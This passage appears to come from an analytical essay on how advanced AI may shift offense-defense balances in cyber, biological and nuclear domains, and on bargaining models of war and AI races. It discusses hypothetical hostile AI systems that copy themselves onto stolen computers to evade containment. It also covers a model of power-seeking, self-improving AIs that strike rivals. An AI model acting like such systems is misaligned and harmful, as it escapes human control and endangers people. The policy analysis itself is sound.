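The trend seems fairly solid up to that point. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI gets a similar figure, 4.2 months, from separate data on software tasks collected by the research nonprofit METR. But AISI warns that these numbers cannot show when AI will reach a particular threshold or how it would perform against well-defended systems.

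### Why a test of attack cannot measure a balance

Zero Energy took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, but these figures don't show that attack is vastly cheaper than defense. The five months went into designing a whole network and test, and the $168 excludes the cost of developing the model.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, AISI measured the cost of attacking one fixed defense. That cost is falling quickly. GPT-6 Astra's median run cost $429, and its successor's cost about 60% less. The test doesn't show how much the cost would rise if the defender spent more, especially on the same models. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra had first searched the network for weaknesses and engineers had fixed what it found. AISI's results are consistent with a later attack costing $200, costing $200,000 or failing completely.

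The absence of a security team matters too. If defenders have an independent 5% chance of noticing and stopping an agent at each of 32 steps, the agent gets through about 19% of the time. With a 10% chance at each step, it gets through about 3% of the time. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how a modest ability to catch intruders can defeat a long attack.

A 3% success rate could be very good for a criminal, who can attack a hundred companies and expect to get into three. It would be much less useful to a government that needs to disable one specific rival on a given day. A technology might therefore produce a lot of cybercrime without giving states much reason to attack each other.

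The best test would have equally capable AI systems attack and defend at several levels of spending. Early experiments with AI on both sides have had mixed results. Attackers have taken over simulated corporate networks, sometimes by using the defenders' own management software, while defenders of simulated military networks have often held out or reached a stalemate.

### What the same systems can do for defenders

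Defenders' best results with AI are in finding flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition run by DARPA, the U.S. military research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organizers had planted in real software, as well as others they had not planted. It also reports that Google's Big Sleep agent discovered a critical flaw in a widely used database engine. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of its own research platform, and fixed several real problems.

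Developers can give defenders a head start by restricting access to a new model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). But AISI reported a similar result for GPT-5.5 about three weeks later, and Axios concluded that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected.

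Restrictions stop working altogether once open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have similar abilities. In 2025 open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal cyber evaluations, and AISI later found a smaller gap. AISI does not know whether open-weight models will match the frontier's more recent jumps as quickly.

Even a long head start does little to help defenders if they cannot install patches. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that writing a patch has historically been quicker than installing it. Installation can require downtime, interfere with other systems or cause an outage. AI might therefore help defenders more by testing patches than by writing them. Some flaws, particularly in hardware, may have no easy patch.

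Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected nine common arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers, nine that it favors defenders, and 48 other features of such conflict. He asked how AI might change each and identified 44 likely effects.

Several of these help defenders:

- Defenders can run powerful models on their own computers. An attacker inside someone else's network has to use very little computing power or send data out, either of which limits the attack or risks discovery.
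- They can slow an intruder down, for example by requiring a person to approve the deletion of important files.
- AI could review enormous amounts of old code that people have neither the time nor the interest to check.
- It could also do routine security work for organizations that cannot afford experts.

Other effects help attackers. AI will produce more software to protect, and its own components can be open to manipulation. If many organizations rely on the same AI to write or defend their software, one weakness could expose them all. Attackers who can easily repeat their attempts are also more likely to succeed at least once, so leaders may start to rely on cyberattacks they would once have considered too uncertain.

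Faster repair can create a first-strike advantage. An attacker can use a secret flaw only until the defender finds it, so if AI shortens that time, the attacker has more reason to strike early in a crisis. Lohn notes that this pressure would ease if AI also made replacement flaws easy to find.

CSET concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI favors attack or defense in cyberspace. It thinks defenders could gain more if AI does their routine work reliably and they keep up with new discoveries, but that this is far from guaranteed. Bengio and colleagues likewise think the balance depends partly on choices about research funding, standards and who gets access to models. They note that operators of critical systems are slow to adopt AI tools when there is no established way to check their quality, while attackers can use any tool that works.

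The evidence can also change quickly. In February 2026 their report attributed the limits of autonomous cyberattacks to AI's inability to carry out long sequences of steps reliably. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones.

### Biological weapons and protection from them

A biological attack requires someone to work successfully with living material, so good answers from an AI system are not enough. AI does very well on written tests. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Measuring whether AI's answers help people in a laboratory is harder, and researchers usually have to use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

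In a randomized trial of 153 novices, some participants could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. The main endpoint was completing the whole series of laboratory tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group did, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

This is evidence against the idea that those models could turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. But if the groups were about equal in size, only about four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the trial could have missed a near doubling of the success rate. It also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training, or about the stronger models released since.

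Other studies disagree about how much AI helps people acquire a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues describe one in which AI without safeguards helped substantially with proxy tasks, and earlier studies that found small effects or none.

Developers have had to act before the question is settled. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models as a precaution. OpenAI and Anthropic said they lacked definitive evidence that their models had reached the dangerous level, but Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would find some. Such judgments show that a developer is worried about a risk, but they don't measure how much its model would help an attacker.

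Specialized biological AI tools may help experts more than novices. In one experiment, researchers used an AI model to design a substantially modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. Only 3% of the 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards. A designer still has to make and test what the model proposes, and many AI designs don't work.

Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening makes it harder to turn a computer design into a physical pathogen, even if the AI system that made the design had no safeguards. It fails if an attacker finds a supplier that doesn't screen, or if the screening software doesn't recognize an altered sequence.

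If prevention fails, health authorities can try to detect an outbreak early. If cases double every three days, a two-week delay multiplies them by about 25. AI might speed up detection and the design of vaccines and drugs, and Bengio and colleagues think this will probably be a key part of the response. But people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccines.

Clean indoor air and protective masks avoid some of this delay because they can work against a pathogen that nobody has identified yet. They can also shrink an outbreak without preventing every infection. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If cleaner air prevents 40% of those infections and masks prevent half of the rest, the number falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. A software defense, by contrast, may fail because of one missed flaw.

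Protective equipment only helps if it is available before the outbreak and people use it. It could also be destabilizing if only one side has it, because that side would have less to fear from releasing a disease. Making it widely available would avoid much of that problem.

Biology gives attackers a serious advantage over unprepared societies, but much of that advantage comes from things governments could change. The trial doesn't show that current AI has made biological attack easy, and it leaves open whether future AI will.

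### Finding nuclear forces

Large nuclear powers protect many of their weapons by hiding them in submarines or on mobile launchers. To disarm such a state, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of these weapons at about the same time. AI could help find them by combining data from many sensors and picking out faint signals that human analysts would miss.

AI cannot recover a signal that no sensor recorded, though. Seawater blocks radar and most light, so searchers depend heavily on sound. The submarine's owner can make the submarine quieter, use decoys that sound like it, or jam and destroy the sensors. AI would help the owner too, for example by working out which decoys are most likely to fool a detection system.

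Suppose a state has eight submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker finds all eight only about 43% of the time, and a single missed submarine could still destroy many cities. But a new way of detecting one submarine might well work on the others too. In the extreme case, the attacker would have a 90% chance of finding the whole fleet. A large fleet therefore protects its owner much less against a breakthrough in sensing than against the chance detection of individual submarines.

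Satellites can photograph mobile missile launchers, using radar at night or through cloud, and AI can search the images far faster than people can. But a launcher moving at 40 kilometers per hour could be up to 20 kilometers away by the end of a missile's 30-minute flight, anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometers. To hit it, the attacker would need to keep tracking it and redirect the missile in flight. The defender could hide launchers in tunnels, build decoys or interfere with the satellites.

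AI might also improve missile defense, particularly by helping it tell real warheads from decoys. Stopping a full nuclear attack would still be extremely difficult. If each of 100 warheads has a 95% chance of being intercepted, independently of the others, the chance of stopping them all is only about 0.6%. If a first strike has already reduced the retaliation to 10 warheads, the chance rises to about 60%. Missile defense is therefore much more useful to a state that strikes first, which gives rivals reason to regard it as a threat.

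An attacker might instead try to disrupt the communications that leaders use to order a launch. Lohn thinks AI agents that can act without outside instructions could be more useful against classified or disconnected networks. But they might need a lot of computing power there, which would make them harder to hide. Success on AISI's ranges is weak evidence that AI could attack these networks, because the ranges imitate company networks.

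Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a very intelligent AI seems plausible for large and varied arsenals, but it is less reassuring for a state with only one submarine at sea or a few launchers. Both assessments are judgments about how well states will be able to hide their own forces and find their rivals', and no public test comes close to settling that.

### Defenders who have to obey the law

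Attempts to rate whole domains are necessarily speculative. One from 2025 rated biology as strongly offense-dominant, cyberspace as moderately so, and physical defense as dependent on the circumstances. It rated the effects of AI on public debate and individual persuasion as unclear. It also pointed out that defensive AI has to obey the law while offensive AI does not, a problem that capability tests usually miss.

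A hostile system could copy itself onto stolen computers and pay people with stolen money. A company's defensive system could not legally enter those computers to remove it without the owners' permission. Even a police system might need legal authority in every country where the copies were running. If the hostile system gained power without breaking any law, there might be no legal basis for stopping it.

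The law also gives defenders advantages. They can openly buy computing power, hire staff, share warnings and ask companies and governments for help, while a system in hiding cannot do most of this. Governments can also change the rules, and some already have the authority to disrupt attacks inside foreign networks.

Legal limits matter most when a private defender faces a criminal or a runaway AI system, and less between hostile states, whose armed forces can operate abroad and are unlikely to obey a rival's laws during a war. Humans trying to contain an AI system may therefore face a worse offense-defense balance than two governments with the same technology would.

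### From measured abilities to superintelligent weapons

None of this evidence concerns the weapons that worry pessimists most, such as the microscopic machines in Yudkowsky's scenario. Nobody has built such a weapon or tested a defense against one. The belief that a superintelligence would find one depends on Tyre's point that attackers choose the domain and on assumptions about what physics and engineering will allow.

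AISI's trend measures tasks by the time a human expert needs to do them, so extending it would not show whether a model could do a task that no human expert could. A model that does a month of expert work in an afternoon would be a serious danger to poorly defended networks, but that ability wouldn't show whether it could invent a weapon against which no defense works.

It also would not show what a defender with the same model could do. If software follows the pattern in Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, better models could make attacks easier for a while but eventually make secure software much harder to attack. Researchers could start to find out by repeating tests like Zero Energy after defenders have used the same model to repair the network.

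## How first-strike advantages and shifting power block peaceful bargains

War harms both sides, so two powers with a fair idea of how a war would end should prefer to agree on that outcome in advance. A weapon that makes attacking easy doesn't explain why they would fight instead. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, built a simple model of this puzzle, and several writers on AI have since used his answer.

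### Why some peaceful division normally beats fighting

Suppose two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can start a fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. On average, fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus $20). Both therefore do better with any split that gives each more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

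To make this general, call the size of the prize 1 and let $x$ be the share that goes to side A, with the rest going to side B. If they fight, A wins everything with probability $p$. War costs A an amount $c_A$ and costs B an amount $c_B$, both measured against what the prize is worth to them. War is then worth $p - c_A$ to A and $1 - p - c_B$ to B, so both prefer peace whenever

$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B.$$

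This interval is the bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that each side prefers to fighting. Its width is $c_A + c_B$, so there is always some room for a deal as long as war costs anything, even if one side is much stronger. If A has a 90% chance of winning and war costs each side 0.1, A will insist on at least 0.8 of the prize, and B will accept anything above zero because its expected payoff from war is zero.

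The result also assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling with their countries and that the prize can be divided. Fearon thinks the first assumption is usually true, with Hitler as a possible exception. Some prizes seem indivisible, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy, but the sides can usually find another way to share the value. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. A lead in AI might also be hard to split, but the side that has it could offer the others money or access to its AI systems.

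If a deal is nearly always available, rational powers need some special reason to miss it. Fearon finds two that he considers convincing.

The first obstacle is private information. If both people in the $100 example are sure they would win, each values a fight at $80 and no split can satisfy them both. They can't resolve this by telling each other how strong they are, because each has a reason to exaggerate to get a better deal. Proving strength can also reduce it, because a state that reveals a secret software flaw shows its rival what to patch.

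The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal that is good for both sides fails because one of them will have reason to break it later. This can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's two reasons to a race for superintelligence, commitment problems are the more important of the two.

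### What a first-strike advantage does to the range

Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk to himself, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, though, neither can trust the other to keep the peace.

To put this in the model, let $p_f$ be A's chance of winning if it strikes first, and $p_s$ its chance if B strikes first. A will keep the peace only if its share is at least what it could get by attacking, so $x \geq p_f - c_A$. The same reasoning for B gives $x \leq p_s + c_B$. Both conditions can hold only if

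$$p_f - p_s \leq c_A + c_B.$$

A stable division exists only if the advantage of striking first is no greater than the combined costs of war. Suppose whoever strikes first has a 70% chance of winning, so that $p_f = 0.7$, $p_s = 0.3$, and the advantage is 0.4.

| | War costs each side 0.1 | War costs each side 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Smallest share that keeps A from attacking** | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| **Largest share for A that keeps B from attacking** | 0.4 | 0.55 |
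| **Stable divisions** | None | 0.45 to 0.55 |

In the first column, both sides would still be better off with a deal. An equal split would give each side 0.5, while a war that both started at the same moment would give each only 0.4. But either side could get 0.6 by attacking while the other kept its word. In business, expecting to deal with each other again discourages cheating. It doesn't help here, because the attack would destroy the victim, leaving it unable to punish the attacker later.

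As in the break-even formula for a first strike, more destruction can make peace easier, while the ability to disarm a rival makes it harder. Extra damage to both sides, including damage from retaliation, moves them from the first column toward the second. A disarming weapon increases the advantage of striking first and may also reduce the attacker's losses, since the victim can do less damage in return. If the costs in the second column stayed at 0.25 for a side that was struck first but fell to 0.1 for a side that struck first, the stable divisions would disappear again. An AI system that finds hidden submarines could therefore threaten peace more than one that designs a more powerful bomb.

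Fearon distinguishes a first-strike advantage from two other things that people may mean by an offensive advantage. New weapons might reduce the losses an attacker expects without improving its chance of winning, which narrows the range of deals both sides prefer to war but cannot close it. Or they might make the outcome of a war less predictable, which can deter cautious leaders and widen that range. Only better odds for whoever strikes first can remove every stable deal, so knowing that a technology is offense-dominant isn't enough to tell whether it could block a peaceful bargain.

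Fearon thinks a first-strike advantage usually narrows the range of bargains both sides would accept, rather than eliminating it, and so makes a dispute over something else harder to settle. He points out that even in July 1914, when leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, they did not reason that one side would attack regardless of what diplomats agreed. They had lived at peace for years with the same weapons.

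Advanced AI might weaken that reassurance. If a new way of disarming a rival appeared within months, the powers would have no experience of living with it peacefully. They would also have less time to find a division that both could accept under the new conditions.

### Reciprocal fear

A stable division can exist and still fail because the two sides fear each other. In 1960 Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Each side may strike because it thinks the other is about to, even though neither wants a war.

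The case with costs of 0.25 shows how this could happen. Suppose the sides divide the prize equally, and each has an even chance in a war that both start at once. A's results are then:

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| **A attacks** | 0.45 | 0.25 |

A should wait if it thinks the chance that B will attack is below 20%. Above that, A does better by striking first, even though it would have been happy with peace.

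Suppose A sees a 5% chance that B simply wants a war. That alone isn't enough to make A attack. But if A also sees a 20% chance that B has become frightened enough to strike, the total is about 25%, and A should attack. B can reason about A in the same way. If war costs were 0.4 instead of 0.25, the chance of being attacked that justifies striking first would rise to 50%, so each side could distrust the other more without attacking.

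Fearon doubts that fear alone would often start a war in this way. If two states both prefer peace and their only problem is coordination, they should be able to talk to each other. The political scientist Robert Powell went further in 1989 and argued that rational adversaries would not fall into this spiral at all.

Talking should help, but an aggressor would make the same reassuring statements as a frightened state. Talking also takes time, which leaders would not have if an attack could disarm them within minutes of the first warning. Reciprocal fear therefore seems most dangerous when states expect to lose fairly little in a war, the advantage of moving first is large, and warnings are short or unreliable.

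### When one side is getting stronger

In the discussion so far, the balance of power has stayed the same while the two sides bargained. A rising power creates a different problem, even if nobody gains by striking first. It can offer its rival a good deal today, but the rival knows that the rising power will be able to demand more once it is stronger.

Fearon models this by letting A propose a new division of the prize every year. B can accept it or go to war, and the winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on. Let $\delta$ be the discount factor, meaning that a share received next year is worth $\delta$ times as much as the same share received now. If A's chance of winning is $p_1$ this year and $p_2$ in every later year, B attacks immediately when

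$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-\delta)^2.$$

Suppose $\delta = 0.9$, so that holding the whole prize forever is worth ten times as much as holding it for one year. A has a 50% chance of winning a war this year and an 80% chance from next year on. Fighting reduces B's payoff by 1, a tenth of the prize's total value.

If B fights now, it can expect half of 10, minus 1, or 4. If it waits, A will demand 90% of the prize every year from next year on, because that is the most B would give up without fighting. The remaining 10% is worth 0.9 to B today. Even if A gave B this year's entire prize to keep it from attacking, B would have only 1.9 in total, less than the 4 it can expect from fighting now.

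A would like to promise B half the prize forever, which would be worth 5 to B and would leave A better off than a war. But next year A will have no reason to keep the promise, so B attacks now. In Fearon's account, a declining state fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it never expects to be attacked.

The size of the shift matters a great deal. If A's chance rose only from 50% to 55%, B could get as much as 4.15 by waiting, and A could offer B enough to prevent war.

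Whether A can compensate B also depends on how fast power shifts. Suppose A's chance of winning rose to 80% in four yearly steps, passing through 56.5%, 63.5% and 71.5%. A could then compensate B at every step, but only by leaving B at least 95% of the prize in each of the four years before A's chance reached 80%. A government might find that hard to explain at home, but it would lose less than by going to war.

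Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of war that look different. A first-strike advantage creates such a shift, because a side that waits may see its chance of winning fall from 70% to 30% when its rival strikes. So does giving up something that makes its owner stronger in future disputes, such as the Golan Heights, which Israel captured in 1967. Advanced chips might be similar, since a state that gave up part of its supply to settle one dispute would be weaker in the next.

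Powell also shows that a deal both sides would prefer to war always exists in these cases, even with a large first-strike advantage, but the states have no way to commit themselves to it. He describes another route to war that needs no shift in power. If two rivals have to pay for large forces forever to deter each other, one of them may conclude that a war to remove the threat would cost less in the long run. Offense-dominant weapons can produce ever-growing arms races, which would make such a war more tempting.

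History supports taking declining powers seriously. Fearon cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon points out that a rising state can protect itself by giving away some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes "compensated" their rivals, which made the shift in power smaller.

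### A race between attack and defense

The most extreme shift in power would occur if the first advanced AI system could attack before the second was ready to defend itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe this case in their lag-attack-defense model of AI systems that plan strategically, seek power, and can improve themselves. In the model, an attack permanently disables any system that has not completed a defense, and a completed defense stops every attack.

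Both systems first go through a "takeoff", the period in which they become able to act on their own and to plan an attack or a defense. The first system can attack once it has completed its takeoff and prepared the attack. The second starts later, by the length of the lag, and then has to complete its own takeoff and prepare its defense. Since the takeoff takes equally long for both, it cancels out, and the first system prevails if

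$$\text{attack time} < \text{lag} + \text{defense time}.$$

Starting first gives the attacker an advantage. If attack and defense each take ten days to prepare and the defender starts one day late, the defender loses.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to turn rough beliefs about these times into a probability. In their example, a person expects the lag to last months and attack and defense to take days, with defense about twice as fast as attack. That person might be 70% confident that the lag is longest and defense time shortest, 20% confident that the lag is longest and attack time shortest, and 1% confident in each of the two orderings in which defense takes longest.

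The leader wins in all of these cases, which together have a probability of 0.92. In the other 8%, attack takes longer than either the lag or the defense alone. The leader could still win some of those cases, because the lag and the defense time might add up to more than the attack time. So 0.92 is a lower bound on the chance that a single system prevails, given those beliefs.

They also give two examples in which each time follows a bell curve. The table shows averages, with standard deviations after the ± sign. Any unit of time works, such as days, as long as it is the same throughout.

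| Lag | Attack time | Defense time | Chance that one system prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | About 1 |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | About 0.003 |

These outcomes are nearly certain partly because the standard deviations are small. Nobody knows to within a few days how long a future AI system would need to prepare an attack. If the standard deviation of the attack time in the second row were 15 instead of 3, the chance that one system prevails would rise from 0.3% to about 22%. The examples are meant to show which quantities matter, not to forecast outcomes.

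The simplest version of the model also makes some strong assumptions:

- There are only two systems, and each knows which of them is ahead.
- The leader always attacks and the other always defends.
- Both need the same time for a takeoff, an attack or a defense.
- The three times settle the outcome completely, with no role for luck or for how many resources each side has.
- The systems meet only once, choose without seeing what the other has chosen, and do not bargain.

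Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first two. In one version, the leader compares the value of winning, of failing and of leaving its rival alone. Suppose, for illustration, that these are worth 1, 0 and 0.5. The leader then attacks if its chance of success is above 50%. If a failed attack were worth −4, because the victim would cut off trade or hit back, the leader would need a chance above 90%. An estimate of 92% would barely justify an attack, and a slightly more cautious system would leave its rival alone.

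A later version lets the laggard attack too. If the leader has chosen to defend itself, the laggard's attack succeeds only if

$$\text{attack time} + \text{lag} < \text{defense time}.$$

If the laggard is ten days behind the leader and needs six days to attack, its attack can succeed only if the leader needs more than 16 days to prepare its defense. This could happen only with a technology that strongly favors attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the laggard to attack rarely, because while it prepares an attack it has no defense if the leader strikes first.

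They also expect the leader to attack rather than defend, because they rank a failed attack about as high as a successful defense. In both cases the leader survives but faces a hostile rival. That ranking is doubtful if the rival could retaliate, and the ranking may be why the extension changes their conclusions so little.

Not knowing who is ahead makes both systems more cautious. A system that might be behind risks a failed attack and a rival's strike while it has no defense. In Fearon's account, private information helps cause war by preventing a deal, but when no deal is possible anyway, it can help prevent an attack.

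The most important assumption here is that the systems do not bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it with Fearon's argument. The laggard has no reason to make concessions if the leader can accept them and still attack, and the concessions might make the leader stronger. They acknowledge that the leader might keep a deal if it stood to gain a lot from trade. A reliable way for AI systems to commit to deals would weaken the assumption even more.

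Their model starts when the first system begins its takeoff. From then on, the leader has limited time to strike, because its advantage ends once the laggard has a defense. Before the takeoff, the laggard has limited time, because it can still attack the leader's data centers but may be helpless later. In a race between states, each side could therefore have a reason to strike, but at different times.

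### Why a race could provoke an attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, base their case against racing on that earlier window. They address Americans who want to build superintelligence before China does, and who assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

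If superintelligence let the United States defeat a nuclear-armed rival without fear of retaliation, that rival would have to treat the American project as a threat to its existence. It would have a reason to attack data centers and chip factories while it still could. It might use cyberweapons or conventional missiles and hope to keep the war limited.

According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions. The first is that its rivals don't understand what is at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The second is that it keeps the project secret, but the energy use, construction and supply chains would be hard to hide. The third is that its rivals think they have a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that nobody could slow down for safety without risking defeat.

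If rivals can steal the project's results by spying, the United States will not keep its lead, but security good enough to stop them gives them more reason to attack. Tight security would probably also concentrate the project in a few places, which would make it an easier target.

In the worked example above, suppose that A, the leader, will be certain to win any war from next year on. If B waits, it can get at most 1, by taking the entire prize this year and nothing afterward. If it fights now, it gets 5 minus the cost of the war. B should therefore attack unless the war would cost it more than 4, or 40% of everything at stake.

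B would surely lose more than that in a full nuclear war. But if B thought its attack had only a 20% chance of leading to a nuclear war that destroyed everything it valued, the expected loss from escalation would be 2, and it should attack. At a 50% chance, the expected loss would be 5, and it should not attack.

So the argument depends largely on whether a limited attack would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman think a government might believe it would. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which players who fell behind regularly resorted to military force. The game is useful but limited evidence, because its players didn't have to live with the consequences.

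A rival would also have to recognize the danger in time to attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in ability, since rivals could match gradual progress or interfere with it. But a very sudden leap might end before any rival could organize an attack. The risk of war seems greatest if progress is fast enough to frighten rivals but slow enough for them to notice and respond.

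They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as Jervis's stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, that state gets 2 and the other gets 0.

On these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. That supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that states need only limited trust. But the result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If the lone racer got 9 instead of 2, the required chance would be 50%, and if it got more than 10, racing would always be better. Katzke and Futerman assign a low value because they expect the winner to face war, loss of control over its own AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home.

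Someone who thinks these dangers are smaller will reach a different conclusion. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and considers that outcome just as bad, so it goes ahead. Both governments could make this calculation at the same time, even if neither wants a race.

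### Whether the leader can reassure its rivals

A leader might avoid an attack without giving up its project if it could convince its rivals that it would never use its advantage to destroy them. Patell and Guest call such destruction "trampling" and ask how the United States could credibly rule it out. They treat such a commitment as one option among several and spend much of their paper explaining why it would be hard to make.

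A promise made today is hard to rely on because it has to hold after power has shifted. A penalty for breaking it that looks large now might seem trivial to a country that AI has made enormously richer and stronger. Intentions can change too. Current leaders may discover that they like being dominant, and even a government that sincerely intends to show restraint can't be sure what its successors will do.

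Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't work well. Suppose avoiding a war is worth 50 to a peaceful leader and 150 to an aggressive one. The extra 100 is the value of the chance to dominate everyone later. The aggressive leader would pay at least as much for a reassuring gesture as the peaceful one would, so rivals can't use the gesture to tell which kind of leader they face.

A penalty for breaking the promise is more useful, because it falls only on a leader who breaks it. In the model in Patell and Guest's appendix, the penalty can prevent an attack if it is at least as large as an aggressive leader's gain from domination. Breaking a public promise carries some penalty, since the leader may lose the trust of voters and other countries. But voters might not object if breaking the promise made their country dominant, and a dominant country would have little need for other countries'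 trust. Patell and Guest also suggest giving Congress more control over first strikes and appointing officials with a record of restraint. They don't expect any one such measure to be enough.

Their more speculative proposals would make the penalty larger or remove the ability to attack:

- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked anyone, its hosts could seize or destroy the chips. This avoids the problem of when to return the deposit, but the chips might be worth too little to matter, or American forces might simply take them back.
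- Some weapons could have built-in limits, so that they worked only after an enemy attack or stopped working inside a rival's territory. Rivals would have to be sure that nobody could fool or remove the limits, and that the United States had no other weapons capable of a first strike.
- American AI systems could lack the ability to help with trampling, or refuse to do so. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and rivals would also need to know that no secret systems existed. An apparently harmless system might still invent a dangerous technology or help to build a successor without the same limits.

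Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States seems very unlikely to accept this kind of outside control today, and they are not convinced that it should. They think that if rivals were certain the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it against them, reassuring them would be difficult and might require technical breakthroughs.

They are more hopeful because rivals will probably be uncertain. Suppose a rival sees a 40% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 50% chance that it would then use it to trample others. The overall chance is 10%. Measures that halved only the last figure would reduce the total to 5%, which might be enough to make waiting look better than war. If the rival expected to catch up within a few years, it might only have to trust the United States until then.

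This goal is more modest than making trampling impossible, and it fits the bargaining model well. A rival can prefer peace without a guarantee, though it must believe that waiting is less dangerous than attacking. Some measures meant to reassure it could have the opposite effect. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon announced new rules for weapons derived from AI, rivals might conclude that it expected to have such weapons soon.

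## Deterrence by retaliation and by sabotage

A country that cannot convince its rivals that it is harmless may still deter them from attacking. Neither Russia nor the United States can defend its cities against a large nuclear strike, but each can destroy the other's cities even after absorbing one. This ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage, called a second-strike capability, can keep the peace between two powers when neither can defend itself.

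An attacker would also have to destroy almost all of a state's warheads to avoid devastating retaliation. If a surprise attack destroyed 95% of a state's 600 warheads, the state would still have 30, enough to ruin the attacker. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), the two Carnegie Endowment scholars argue that most leaders would therefore not attempt such a strike unless certain of complete success, and that AI cannot give them that certainty.

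### What the threat depends on

Retaliation deters an attack only if the victim's forces survive, the victim knows who attacked, the attacker believes the threat, and the victim can reach something the attacker values. Powerful AI could strengthen or weaken each of these conditions.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the most plausible way for AI to prevent retaliation may be a cyberattack on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons. The attack would only have to delay the response until the attacker had destroyed the remaining weapons. But nobody can rehearse the attack on the real target without risking an accidental nuclear war. Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), also lists the impossibility of realistic testing as one of the main obstacles to a disarming strike. He adds that defenders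 can disconnect their networks from the outside world and find other ways to deliver a bomb.

Backup copies could help an AI system survive an attack, but survival alone is not enough to deter one. A copy cannot retaliate without access to weapons, or to people and factories that could make them. Hidden weapons deter nobody until their owner reveals that they exist, and doing so may help a rival find them.

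States already have ways to retaliate after their leaders are dead. British prime ministers write "letters of last resort" to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, and the Soviet Union built Dead Hand to launch a retaliatory strike if an attack cut off its leadership. AI could make automated retaliation faster and harder to disable. The threat would be more believable because it would no longer depend on whether anyone still wanted to carry it out, but mistakes would also be harder to stop. If such a system had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of launching in error, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in 50 years would be about 5%. If two rivals each had one, the chance would be nearly 10%.

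A missile can be traced to its launch site, but a cyberattack, an assassination or an engineered disease may leave no clear evidence of who was responsible. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 50 if the victim retaliated. The threat of retaliation deters the attack only if the attacker sees more than a 20% chance that the victim will identify it and hit back. AI could help investigators trace an attack, or help the attacker plant evidence against someone else.

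Even if the victim knows who attacked, retaliation will not undo the damage, and it may provoke another attack. An attacker might expect surviving leaders to hold back, particularly after limited damage. Few people doubt that a nuclear power would respond to the destruction of its capital, but a threat to bomb an attacker for causing a week-long blackout is much harder to believe. Kreps and colleagues report that Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, expects that making threats credible against limited or deniable attacks will be a central difficulty in protecting AI projects.

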